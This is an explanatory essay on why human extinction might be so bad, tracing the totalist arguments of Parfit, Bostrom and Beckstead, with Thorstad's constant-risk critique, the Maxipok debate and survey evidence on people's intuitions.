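# Why human extinction would be so bad: the totalist case in Parfit, Bostrom and Beckstead

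## Why did Parfit think killing everyone far worse than killing 99%?

Human extinction would be a catastrophe for the deaths alone, since some eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. It would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing, and if humanity could otherwise last a very long time, those people would far outnumber the dead. Philosophers disagree about whether their absence makes extinction worse, and by how much. The view that it makes extinction enormously worse took its present form in the work of Derek Parfit in 1984, Nick Bostrom in 2003 and Nick Beckstead in 2013.

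Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse, as distinct from which acts morality requires. Totalism is the axiology on which one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of welfare, so an extra good life always adds value. Total utilitarianism adds that we should maximise that sum. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who holds this view can still think extinction terrible for the people it kills, but not for the people who never come to exist. Moderate versions give extra lives some lesser value.

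### Three outcomes

Parfit (1984) made his case in about a page at the end of *Reasons and Persons*, a long book on rationality, personal identity and future generations. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Nobody is likely to dispute that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and extinction. He supposed that most people would choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

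Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second (0.43 seconds, if we compare 5,000 years with a billion). Killing the last 1% of the population would therefore add another 80 million victims and also prevent the rest of that history, which could happen only through them. Parfit counted only a future on Earth, and estimates that include the settlement of space are far higher.

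Parfit then gave two reasons for this ranking, from two groups who otherwise disagree. Classical utilitarians, who measure outcomes by happiness minus suffering, would point to the vast reduction in possible happiness. According to Parfit, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the destruction of mankind the greatest conceivable crime.

Sidgwick's remark was about celibacy. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), he asked whether an act can be right for one person even though it would be disastrous if everyone did it. He wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view", at least on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. But one person may stay celibate, because there is no danger that everyone else will. This example isolates the utilitarian point better than a nuclear war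 does, because nobody dies early. Apart from any hardship for the last generation as it ages, the entire loss consists of people who never exist.

Sidgwick's premises, given elsewhere in the same book, were that the value of a person's happiness cannot depend on when they live, and that human life on average contains more pleasure than pain. He concluded that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. If the average were negative, the same multiplication would favour extinction. Sidgwick accepted this, and said he would judge anything that preserved life to be bad if all life were as undesirable as its worst stretches. His evidence for a positive average was that most people act as if death were among the worst of evils, but this may be better evidence of how strongly people cling to life than of how pleasant they find it.

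Parfit's other argument is for people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness. They care about what Sidgwick had called "ideal goods", which for Parfit meant the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just worldwide community. (Sidgwick himself thought that, on reflection, we value such things only for the happiness they bring.) On this view, extinction would be so bad because it would prevent the highest achievements, which would probably come in future centuries. Parfit's favourite example was non-religious ethics, his own subject. He argued that many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960, so it was the least advanced of the sciences and perhaps had the furthest to go.

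How we measure the loss depends on which of the two grounds we use. On the utilitarian ground, every additional century of decent lives that extinction prevents makes the loss greater. If the highest achievements matter most, a thousand brilliant years might be worth more than a million dull ones.

### Why this does not make Parfit a totalist

Parfit was not a totalist, though those closing pages could easily suggest otherwise on their own. He had given his reasons earlier in the same book, where he considered what he called the Impersonal Total Principle, on which the best outcome, other things being equal, is the one with the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. He imagined ten billion people with excellent lives, and a vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Each person in the larger population has very little, but if there are enough of them, their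 total is higher, just as enough bottles with one drop of milk in each could hold more milk than a few full ones.

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that the larger population would be better. Parfit found it "very hard to accept", and he did not think one could escape it by pointing out that no government will ever face the choice, since only a shortage of resources rules the case out and we can easily imagine the case. He wrote that anyone convinced that the huge, drab population is worse has strong grounds for resisting the total principle.

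Parfit also could not rely on a simple person-affecting view. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they conceive, and so which people are born. A policy that leaves people badly off three centuries from now may be worse for none of them, since without it they would never have existed. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. He wanted a theory, which he called Theory X, that would solve this problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and deal with two further puzzles about adding people to the world. In the book's concluding chapter, he admitted that he had failed to find one, though he thought others could.

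Parfit kept looking for Theory X until his death in 2017. Beard and Kaczmarek traced his late papers and drafts in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. By 2016 he was defending what he called the Simple View, which holds that anyone's existence is in itself good if that person's life is worth living, and that the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit. This resembles totalism, but Parfit was also concerned with quality of life, and denied that enough mediocre lives must always outweigh a smaller number of much better ones. Beard and Kaczmarek think these ideas can be combined into a working Theory X, though Parfit never said so himself.

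His view of extinction is compatible with all this. The Repugnant Conclusion arises when we weigh a great many poor lives against fewer excellent ones, whereas comparing the 99% war with extinction means weighing a long future of possibly excellent lives against no future at all. A person can therefore reject totalism because of the Repugnant Conclusion and still agree with totalists that extinction would be far worse than the war.

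### What the ranking assumes about the survivors

Parfit said how many people die in each war, but his ranking depends on what the survivors of the 99% war go on to do, which he did not specify.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not Parfit's, make this plain. Suppose the Earth always holds 8 billion people who live 80 years each. That means 100 million births a year, and 10^17 lives over a billion years. Call this future F. Let *s* be the chance that humanity gets F after peace, and *r* the chance that it gets F after the 99% war. After the 100% war the chance is zero. The expected value of an outcome is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, then added up. If every life counts as one unit, whether war cuts it short or prevents it from starting, the two drops are:

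- from peace to the 99% war: 7.92 billion + (*s* − *r*)F
- from the 99% war to extinction: 0.08 billion + *r*F

The deaths barely affect the comparison, since 7.92 billion is less than a ten-millionth of F, so the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of *r* to *s*. The drop to extinction is larger only if *r* exceeds roughly half of *s*. Parfit said "very much greater", and if that means ten times greater, *r* must exceed about ten elevenths of *s*. If *s* is 50%, the survivors need a better than 25% chance of regaining the long future for the drop to extinction to be larger, and a better than 45.5% chance, approximately, for it to be ten times larger. If their chance is only 20%, the drop from peace loses about 3 × 10^16 expected lives and the drop to extinction about 2 × 10^16. A consistent totalist would then agree with the majority, against Parfit, that the drop from peace is larger.

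The ranking can hold even if humanity's prospects are poor, provided the 99% war does not make them much worse. Suppose the chance of the billion-year future is only one in a million, with or without that war. Extinction would still eliminate 100 billion expected lives, about thirteen times the number the 99% war would kill.

Parfit's ranking also requires the surviving population to grow back. If it stayed at 80 million for the whole billion years, it would account for 10^15 lives, a hundredth of F. Compared with a peace that was certain to lead to F, the 99% war would then have reduced the total number of lives by 99 times as much as killing the survivors would. The ideal goods require a different kind of recovery, because a large population of subsistence farmers might be happy enough and still never rebuild a laboratory or a university.

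If recovery is unlikely, extinction is no less bad for a totalist, but a war that kills 99% of people becomes nearly as bad, because it too would probably prevent a vast number of future lives. Parfit's claim that extinction would be far worse therefore depends on the survivors probably rebuilding.

### What people say when asked

Parfit described himself as a revisionist by temperament and expected to be in the minority, but he offered no evidence about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed a total of 2,507 participants from the British public, the US public and students at Oxford. They changed his wording slightly, replacing peace with "no catastrophe" and nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. The lesser disaster killed 80% instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. If anything, these changes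 should have made participants more likely to agree with Parfit.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Large majorities ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst, and these participants then judged whether the difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third was greater. Besides the plain version, the researchers wrote four variants for the British and US samples. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing anyone. The third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from losing 80% of people but not from losing everyone. The last described a utopia in which humanity, if it survives at all, returns to its original size and lives on for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of participants who judged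 the difference between the 80% and 100% outcomes to be greater.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit's guess about most people was right in all three samples. Schubert and colleagues explain the result for the plain version of the question by suggesting that people focus on the victims and the number of deaths, and neglect what comes afterwards. The zebra and sterility versions reduce the influence of the immediate deaths. Both clearly changed the British answers, though the effect of sterility in the US sample fell just short of statistical significance. Even in the sterility version, which involves no deaths and is very close to Sidgwick's celibacy case, more than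 half of the British respondents and about seven in ten of the Americans did not judge the end of humanity to be uniquely bad.

The utopia result needs more careful interpretation because that version both adds a splendid future and guarantees full recovery, which sets *r* equal to *s* in the terms used above. The plain version leaves recovery open. A respondent who doubted that a shattered society would rebuild could have chosen the drop from no catastrophe to 80% dying while agreeing with Parfit about the value of every future life. So the jump from 23% to 77% reflects a change in the facts as well as any change in moral attention. The long-term reminder is a milder prompt, but some participants may have taken it as a hint about which answer the researchers had in mind.

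To check the question itself, the team also put it to people who named reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the plain version after giving the expected ranking, 24 agreed with Parfit. The question evidently distinguishes people with different outlooks, but because this group was recruited for its concern about extinction, its answers don't show whether that concern is correct.

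In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a post announcing the results, Schubert conceded that the popular judgment "wasn't particularly stable". Within the original paper, the US and Oxford samples repeated the British pattern. The nearest later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), surveyed people in the United States and China but did not rerun the three-outcome comparison. Between 66% and 70% of each sample called extinction within a century bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. The loss of all human progress, which is close to Parfit's point about ideal goods, was among the reasons people endorsed most strongly. Still, when Americans ranked eight problems for society to tackle, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and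 order. A short course in expected-value reasoning did not raise the priority they gave it.

Surveys cannot settle which drop is greater, but they do weaken the objection that Parfit's ranking offends common sense, because markedly fewer people disagree with him after reading a brief reminder of the long-term consequences. His defenders, though, can hardly claim that the utopia scenario persuaded the majority who agreed with him, since its wording had already settled the hardest factual question in his favour. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more reflection would lead more people to agree with Parfit, and note that those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did so more often. That correlation fits equally well with reflective people being quicker to assume that the survivors would recover. A cleaner test would state the odds of recovery and describe a future about as good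 as the present.

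## How much would extinction lose, and does that favour speed or safety?

Parfit counted only a future on Earth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how many people could live if humanity settled other stars, and how much value is lost while settlement is delayed. The same numbers apply to extinction, which would make the delay permanent.

His main estimate goes like this:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars.
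2. With very advanced technology, a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second. All the stars together would allow 10^55.
3. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or fewer, so these computers could run about 10^38 simulated human minds at once. Bostrom thought that simulating their surroundings would add little to the cost.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10^29.

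Some readers will doubt that a simulated mind could be a person, so Bostrom also gave an estimate for biological humans. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at once, and each second of delay would lose over 10^13 lives. Less than an hour of delay would lose as many lives as the Earth would hold in a billion years at its present population. Both estimates assume technology that nobody has built, though Bostrom rejected a published figure of 10^46 lives per century because it relied on processes that nobody knows how to carry out.

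### Why safety comes before speed

These numbers favour safety over speed. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add 10^29 lives, or 10^13 on the biological estimate, and hardly any charity could compete with that. But a delay loses only the lives that would have been lived during it, while a catastrophe loses all future lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, and Bostrom thought we could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades.

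Suppose a settled future would last T years, each worth v, and our chance of reaching it is P. Its expected value is PvT. A precaution that raises the chance by p but delays settlement by d years changes this to (P + p)v(T − d). The precaution breaks even when d = pT/(P + p). Since P + p cannot be more than 1, the break-even delay is at least pT. If T is a billion years and p is one percentage point, pT is 10 million years, which is Bostrom's figure. If P is about one half, the break-even delay is nearly 20 million years.

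The value of a year, v, has dropped out. The choice between speed and safety therefore doesn't depend on whether the supercluster would hold 10^38 people or 10^23, only on how long the future would last compared with the delay. With a billion years ahead, a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk by one in 100 million. Bostrom concluded that existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. (He thought that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should give more weight to speed, because people alive now might otherwise die before the benefits arrive.)

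Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* uses a simple model to show that the gain from speed is limited even in the best case. In the model, humanity reaches every stage of its development a year early. If something external fixes the end date, such as the stars burning out, we skip a year at today's level and get an extra year at the final level. The gain is the difference between those two years, however long the future is. But if humanity eventually destroys itself with some invention, and discovers it a year early, the end also comes a year early, so we lose the skipped year and gain nothing at the end. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. Bostrom was already considering the case most favourable to speed, because his stars burn down whether or not anyone uses them.

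### Would the future be good?

Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living. He considered this a modest assumption, because people commonly suppose that most lives already are, and because any civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not choose to. If future lives were bad on balance, totalism would reverse his conclusion. Each second of delay would prevent 10^29 miserable lives, and extinction would be better than survival. Sidgwick accepted the same implication for life on Earth.

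Even an unlikely bad future can make the expected value of humanity's survival negative. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of one that is more than nine times as bad as the other is good. A totalist who believed those numbers would have no reason to protect humanity for the sake of its future.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives some grounds for optimism. Terrible pain is easier to cause in humans than rapturous joy, but evolution may explain this. An animal can be killed in minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but it can't gain anything comparable as quickly. Minds with a different origin might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. The paper also predicts that some future people will try to create as much good as possible, and that far fewer will try to create as much bad as possible.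 These points make a good future more plausible, but they don't show how good the future would be on average.

The same paper describes a view on which survival looks like a terrible bet. It can seem that making a wonderful society ten times larger would make it far less than ten times better, while making a hell ten times larger would make it about ten times worse. Suppose there is a limit to how good a future can be, which one happy solar system nearly reaches, but no limit to how bad it can be. Then the worst possible use of the roughly 10^22 star systems within our reach would be over 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good, and even a minuscule chance of it would outweigh everything else. Totalism sets no limit on goodness, so for a totalist, survival is better than extinction as long as the expected sum is positive.

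### Ten billion expected years

In Bostrom's calculation, p is a change in the chance that humanity *ever* gets its long future. Preventing one catastrophe raises that chance by less if other catastrophes may follow. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead 2013) makes more allowance for later catastrophes. It gives civilization at least a 1% chance of lasting the billion years that Earth will stay habitable. If civilization lasts that long, it has at least a 1% chance of settling other stars and surviving for 100 trillion years, about as long as the longest-lived stars will burn. Multiplying 1% by 1% by 100 trillion years gives at least 10 billion expected years.

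Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10,000 years. Beckstead compared this with a worldwide success that made the present century go twice as well, which would be worth one extra century, or a hundredth as much. He thought we could speed up progress by decades at best.

Beckstead chose 1% because a lower number would require more certainty about the distant future than he thought reasonable. This is a good reason not to choose zero, but it gives little reason to prefer 1% to, say, 0.01%. Nearly all of the 10 billion years comes from settling the stars. A 1% chance of a billion years on Earth contributes 10 million years, a thousandth of the total. Without space settlement, the one-in-a-million reduction is worth ten years, and doubling the value of the present century would be ten times better. On the other hand, Beckstead counted only duration, so he treated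 a century in which people fill many star systems as worth no more than ours. He was inclined to think that later centuries would be much better if our descendants kept a decent share of our good values.

Beckstead also saw that speed can change the risk. In a deliberately rough example, he supposed that the next century brings a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, that such a war has a 1% chance of becoming a major nuclear war, and that a major nuclear war has a 1% chance of causing extinction. If getting through this period in 99 years instead of 100 made the initial war 1% less likely, the risk of extinction would fall by one in 100 million. That reduction is worth 100 expected years, a hundred times the year saved. He was open to someone else finding an equally large effect in the other direction. Either way, faster progress would do most of its good or harm by changing the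 risk of extinction.

### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts totalism and expected value for the sake of argument, and still denies that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In his simplest model, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century we survive is worth the same amount, v. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − r)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is:

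v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a 10% risk per century, this comes to nine centuries.

Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving the later risk as it was, raises the expected future from nine centuries to ten. In the 10% of cases where humanity would have died out this century, it now gets this century plus another nine on average, and a tenth of those ten centuries is one. At a 1% risk the expected future is 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk again adds exactly one. Whatever the risk is, making this century perfectly safe never adds more than one century to the expected future.

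At a constant 10% risk per century, the earlier estimates shrink enormously. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth about nine hours instead of Beckstead's 10,000 years, and Bostrom's one-percentage-point reduction is worth ten years instead of 10 million. Speed can also matter as much as safety. If the danger comes with the passing of time, waiting a decade to reduce risk by one percentage point adds about as much risk as it removes. Extinction would still be very bad on this model. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, nine centuries would contain about 117 billion lives, some fourteen times the number of people alive now.

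Assuming that later centuries will be better than ours strengthens the case for reducing risk only a little. Thorstad considers cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If all centuries are equally valuable, this is worth a tenth of a century. If their value grows in proportion to the time elapsed, it is worth half a century, and if it grows with the square of the time, 4.5 centuries. Even cubic growth, which might occur if settlers spread through space in every direction, raises this only to 60.5. If the risk were only 0.2%, the same proportional reduction would be worth 49,950 centuries with quadratic growth. So people who think the danger is very high have a weaker case for reducing it, unless they also expect the danger to pass.

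Many of them do expect this. What Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is now dangerous to itself but will become much safer if it survives the next few centuries. The table shows what he finds if the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and we reduce this century's risk by a tenth. Values are given as multiples of the present century's value.

| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
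|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The period of danger has to be short, since otherwise we probably won't survive it whatever we do now, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect both. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds few details about how that would reduce the risk that much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the worst risks probably come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but engineered diseases could travel between planets with the settlers. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the period of danger, saying it raises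 too many questions for one paper.

But the totalist doesn't need the time of perils hypothesis to be probable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's result holds only if there is almost no chance of getting the risk down to near zero. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 10% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million per century after this one. If it falls, the expected future is about a million centuries long, so removing this century's 10% risk is worth 100,000 centuries. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives 1,000 centuries, about a thousand times what the likely scenario contributes. The two scenarios would contribute equally if the chance of the risk falling were about one in 100,000.

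This reply assumes that the safety would last, and a million safe centuries would require more than a few good institutions. It also assumes that we should average over the scenarios by their expected value, even when one improbable scenario supplies nearly the whole sum. Many people distrust this reasoning when the probabilities are tiny. The reply also requires the probability of a safe future to shrink more slowly than the future grows. Beckstead's figure depends on lasting safety in the same way, because surviving for a trillion centuries would require a risk of roughly one in a trillion per century. Thorstad's criticisms show that lasting safety is far from assured, but they don't justify odds of 100,000 to one against it. His model therefore seems a better argument against precise astronomical figures than against giving the long future great weight.

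### Should we aim only to avoid catastrophe?

Bostrom later turned his conclusion into a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead agreed that such catastrophes matter enormously but thought the rule too narrow. An x% risk of extinction lowers the expected value of the future by x%, and so does a lasting change that makes the whole future x% worse. He called such lasting changes trajectory changes, and counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example.

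A trajectory change is different from faster progress. If Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later. But a different group of men would have written a different US Constitution, and once a constitution is adopted, it is hard to change. Beckstead suggested that better values or social norms might make the entire future a hundredth or a millionth better, and that this could be much easier than preventing a catastrophe. He admitted that we can rarely predict such effects, so he suggested broad measures such as improving education and political systems. However, the effects in his historical examples have lasted centuries, and the argument depends on effects that last millions of years.

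*Beyond Existential Risk* presents a case where Maxipok gives the wrong answer. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. If a future without this government is worth 1 provided we survive, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has a value of 0.95. Refusing is therefore better, but Maxipok favours accepting. If the government instead removed a 20% risk with the same 5% loss of value, refusing would have an expected value of 0.80, and Maxipok would give the right answer.

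Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because the only large gains would then come from moving from the first group to the second. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best path. Forethought's paper replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. The paper also considers whether value has an upper limit that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. A totalist cannot use this defence, because totalism sets no limit on total value.

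A totalist could more plausibly argue that the best use of resources produces thousands of times more value than nearly any other likely use. The paper leaves this open, but points out that different groups might divide up the stars. If a tenth of them went to people who used them in the best way, the future would have about a tenth of its possible value, and raising that share slightly would be a real gain even if it prevented no catastrophe.

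We can make such gains only if they last long enough. The paper suggests that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by making exact copies of themselves, and that star systems may be so easy to defend that the first division of space would be permanent. According to the paper, some such permanent settlement is at least as likely this century as extinction. These mechanisms are speculative, whereas extinction needs no mechanism to make it permanent. Thorstad's constant-risk model doesn't help us choose between the two goals, because it reduces the value of both. At a 10% risk per century, making the whole future 1% better adds 0.09 of a century's value, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.1.

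Instead of Maxipok, the paper recommends paying attention to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including decisions about space and the rights of digital minds. This standard suits totalism better than Maxipok does, because totalists care about the total value of the future. It is also much harder to apply, because nobody knows how to measure a 0.1% improvement in the next billion years, whereas we can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth.

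## Does the case depend on total utilitarianism?

Most of the calculations so far add up welfare as a totalist would. Beckstead wanted to reach a similar conclusion from weaker premises. He imagined a computer program that estimates how good a possible history of the world is. The program divides the history into long periods, such as centuries, scores each one, and combines the scores. He said little about how to score a period and relied instead on four assumptions.

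| Assumption | What it claims | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Period Independence | By and large, how much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods | Averages over all of history, caps on total value, and views on which more flourishing matters less once there has been a lot |
| Additionality | A period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens | Strict person-affecting views |
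| Temporal Impartiality | A period's value does not depend on when it occurs | Discounting welfare merely because it comes later |
| Risk Neutrality | The value of an uncertain prospect is its expected value | Extra caution about gambles, and rules for ignoring small chances |

A total utilitarian can accept all four assumptions, but so can many other people. The assumptions are about which outcomes are better, so they don't commit us to always bringing about the best one. They also leave open what makes a century good. Suppose we score each century by the average welfare of the people alive in it. A century with a trillion people is then no better than one with a million equally happy people, which no totalist could accept. But a million such centuries are still a million times as good as one, so the argument works without a large population as long as the future is long.

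Bostrom's 2003 argument started from utilitarianism, but he thought the loss would be just as enormous if the good included friendship, noble character and beauty. His argument requires only that a person's good not count for less because many others also live well or because it comes later.

Few philosophers dispute Temporal Impartiality, though many economists do. Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years from now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as about 130 times as bad as an identical later one. Some economists reply that without discounting we would have to sacrifice far too much for future generations. Beckstead answered that this gives us reason to doubt that we must always do what is best, not to think that later injuries matter less.

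### The asteroid case

Beckstead considered Period Independence the most important of the four, and defended it with a story. World leaders hire experts to work out whether an asteroid deflection system is worth its cost. The leaders decide that it is, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people who now live in an inaccessible region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that a great many of these people lived wonderful lives in the past. The leaders conclude that the deflection system matters much less than they had thought, because the universe has already contained so much value.

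This seems absurd, since nothing has changed about the asteroids, the cost of the system or the people it would protect. Yet the leaders may be right if additional lives have diminishing value. For example, the value of a history might be the square root of the number of lives in it, counted in units of 100 billion. If one unit of people has lived so far and the system would secure one more, it adds √2 − √1, or 0.41. If the scientists find 10,000 earlier units, it adds only √10,002 − √10,001, or 0.005, about an eightieth as much. An average view can even count against building the system, because saving our descendants lowers the average if the ancient people were happier than our descendants will be.

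Some people care about the shape of history, such as whether things improve or how good the best times are. Beckstead allowed such things to count within a period, but thought that counting them across periods would repeat the leaders' mistake. He added that these concerns often favour survival too. If the peaks of human achievement lie ahead, as Parfit believed, someone who cares only about peaks still has a strong reason to prevent extinction. Beckstead argued that Period Independence had less serious problems than its rivals over a range of cases, though he didn't claim that it fits every intuition. Some of those rivals would hardly change the conclusion. For example, if a view never values a later century at less than half of this one, a billion years of them would still be worth at least five million centuries like ours.

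### Escaping the Repugnant Conclusion

Adding up the value of periods seems to lead quickly to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent lives. If one drab century has a little value, enough drab centuries should eventually outweigh a short history of excellent ones. Beckstead replied that this assumes both that a drab century has positive value and that enough small amounts of value always add up to more than a large amount, and that he had claimed neither.

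On a critical-level view, the value a life adds is its welfare minus some threshold above zero. If the threshold is 5, a life at 100 adds 95 and a drab life at 1 subtracts 4, so a century of drab lives makes history worse. On a lexical view, no number of drab lives can outweigh excellent ones. Both views satisfy all four assumptions, and both let the value of excellent centuries add up without limit, as the extinction argument requires.

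Both views have uncomfortable implications. With the threshold at 5, adding 100 people at welfare 1 lowers total value by 400, while adding ten tormented people at −10 lowers it by only 150, so it would be better to add the tormented people. The simplest lexical views need a cutoff for excellent lives, and no increase in numbers could make up for a trivial drop in welfare across it. Beckstead admitted that such views have many implausible implications, but thought the same of every way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A critical-level theorist also has to be more optimistic about the future than a totalist to think extinction would be bad, because on the critical-level view a long future of mediocre lives would be worse than none.

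Beckstead's assumptions do rule out the view that good periods matter less and less as they accumulate. Strict person-affecting views also violate the assumptions, but they offer little help here, because they give us no reason to prefer the excellent lives to the drab ones if none of the people in either population exists yet.

### If extra lives add nothing

Critics have more reason to attack Additionality. Most people think we have no duty to create happy people, and some philosophers also deny that extra happy lives make the world better. They argue that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. A person who never exists is not worse off for it, because there is no such person. So if creating a happy child affects nobody else, it does not make the outcome better.

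Beckstead objected that the same reasoning applies to misery. Suppose a woman knows that if she has a child, he will live for a few years in pain that nobody can fully relieve. If existing cannot be better for a happy child than never existing, it cannot be worse for this one, so the argument implies that conceiving him makes nothing worse. Hardly anyone accepts that, so the argument's defenders tend to adopt an asymmetric view, on which miserable extra lives make the world worse but happy ones don't make it better.

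He thought that such views fail most badly in cases of extinction:

- Everyone freely decides to have no children. Nobody minds, and everyone alive becomes a little better off. On a strict person-affecting view, this is an improvement.
- In one possible future nearly everyone has an excellent life, but a very small percentage have a painful disease that makes life not worth living. In the other, nobody exists. An asymmetric view counts only the sufferers, so the empty future is better.
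- Space explorers find a lifeless planet where very happy beings will probably evolve, though a few might suffer badly. They destroy it to be safe. An asymmetric view supports them.

The case of voluntary extinction is close to Sidgwick's universal celibacy, but people's intuitions about extinction vary. About a third of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed did not call extinction within a century bad, even though they had not been told that nobody would mind. The case of the diseased minority is harder to dismiss, because any realistic future will contain some lives like theirs.

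Moderate views, which give happy extra lives a reduced weight, can avoid these results, but only if the weight is not too low. Suppose happy extra lives count at 5% and miserable lives keep their full weight. If 95% of future people have lives worth +100 and 5% have lives worth −100, the score per person is 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, so extinction is slightly better on this view.

Giving high weight to the lives of people who would not otherwise exist has implausible implications in other cases. A philanthropist might have to choose between restoring the sight of ten blind people and paying couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have. The blind people would gain sight, while the children would gain whole good lives, including sight, so counting the children fully seems to favour paying the couples. Beckstead conceded that this is implausible and thought no other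 case favoured person-affecting views more. He still found the implications of those views for extinction harder to believe.

### Do the never-born lose anything that counts?

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, gives a more careful defence of neutrality about extra lives. She argues against the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes because of the good lives it would prevent. She agrees with him that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and that coming to exist with a good life benefits the person who lives it. But on what she calls the loss distinction thesis, a person's loss can count against an outcome only if that person exists at some time in that outcome. A miserable child's loss therefore counts, because the child exists and suffers, while the loss to a happy child who never comes to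 exist has no moral weight, however great it is, because it occurs in an outcome that doesn't contain the child.

McMahan relies on a case from Jonathan Glover, in which everyone alive takes a pill that makes them as well off as possible but also infertile. In Roberts's version, existing people have a wellbeing of 10 with the pill and 8 without it, and without it many more people would be born, also with a wellbeing of 10. McMahan thinks that taking the pill would make things worse. Roberts replies that his argument must count the losses of people who never exist, and that she and McMahan disagree about whether those losses count.

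McMahan also describes settling a distant planet, where it is statistically certain that a great many people will flourish and far fewer will be miserable. Roberts says we are permitted to settle it, because each possible settler would have a good chance of a good life. A parent may take a similar gamble for an existing child. Yet she ranks the settled planet, with its miserable minority, below the empty one. Applied to humanity's future, this means we may continue even though, as far as future people are concerned, the result will almost certainly be worse than an empty world. Beckstead had already raised a difficulty for defences that appeal to each person's chances. If different people come to exist depending on how things turn out, those who end up miserable never had a good chance.

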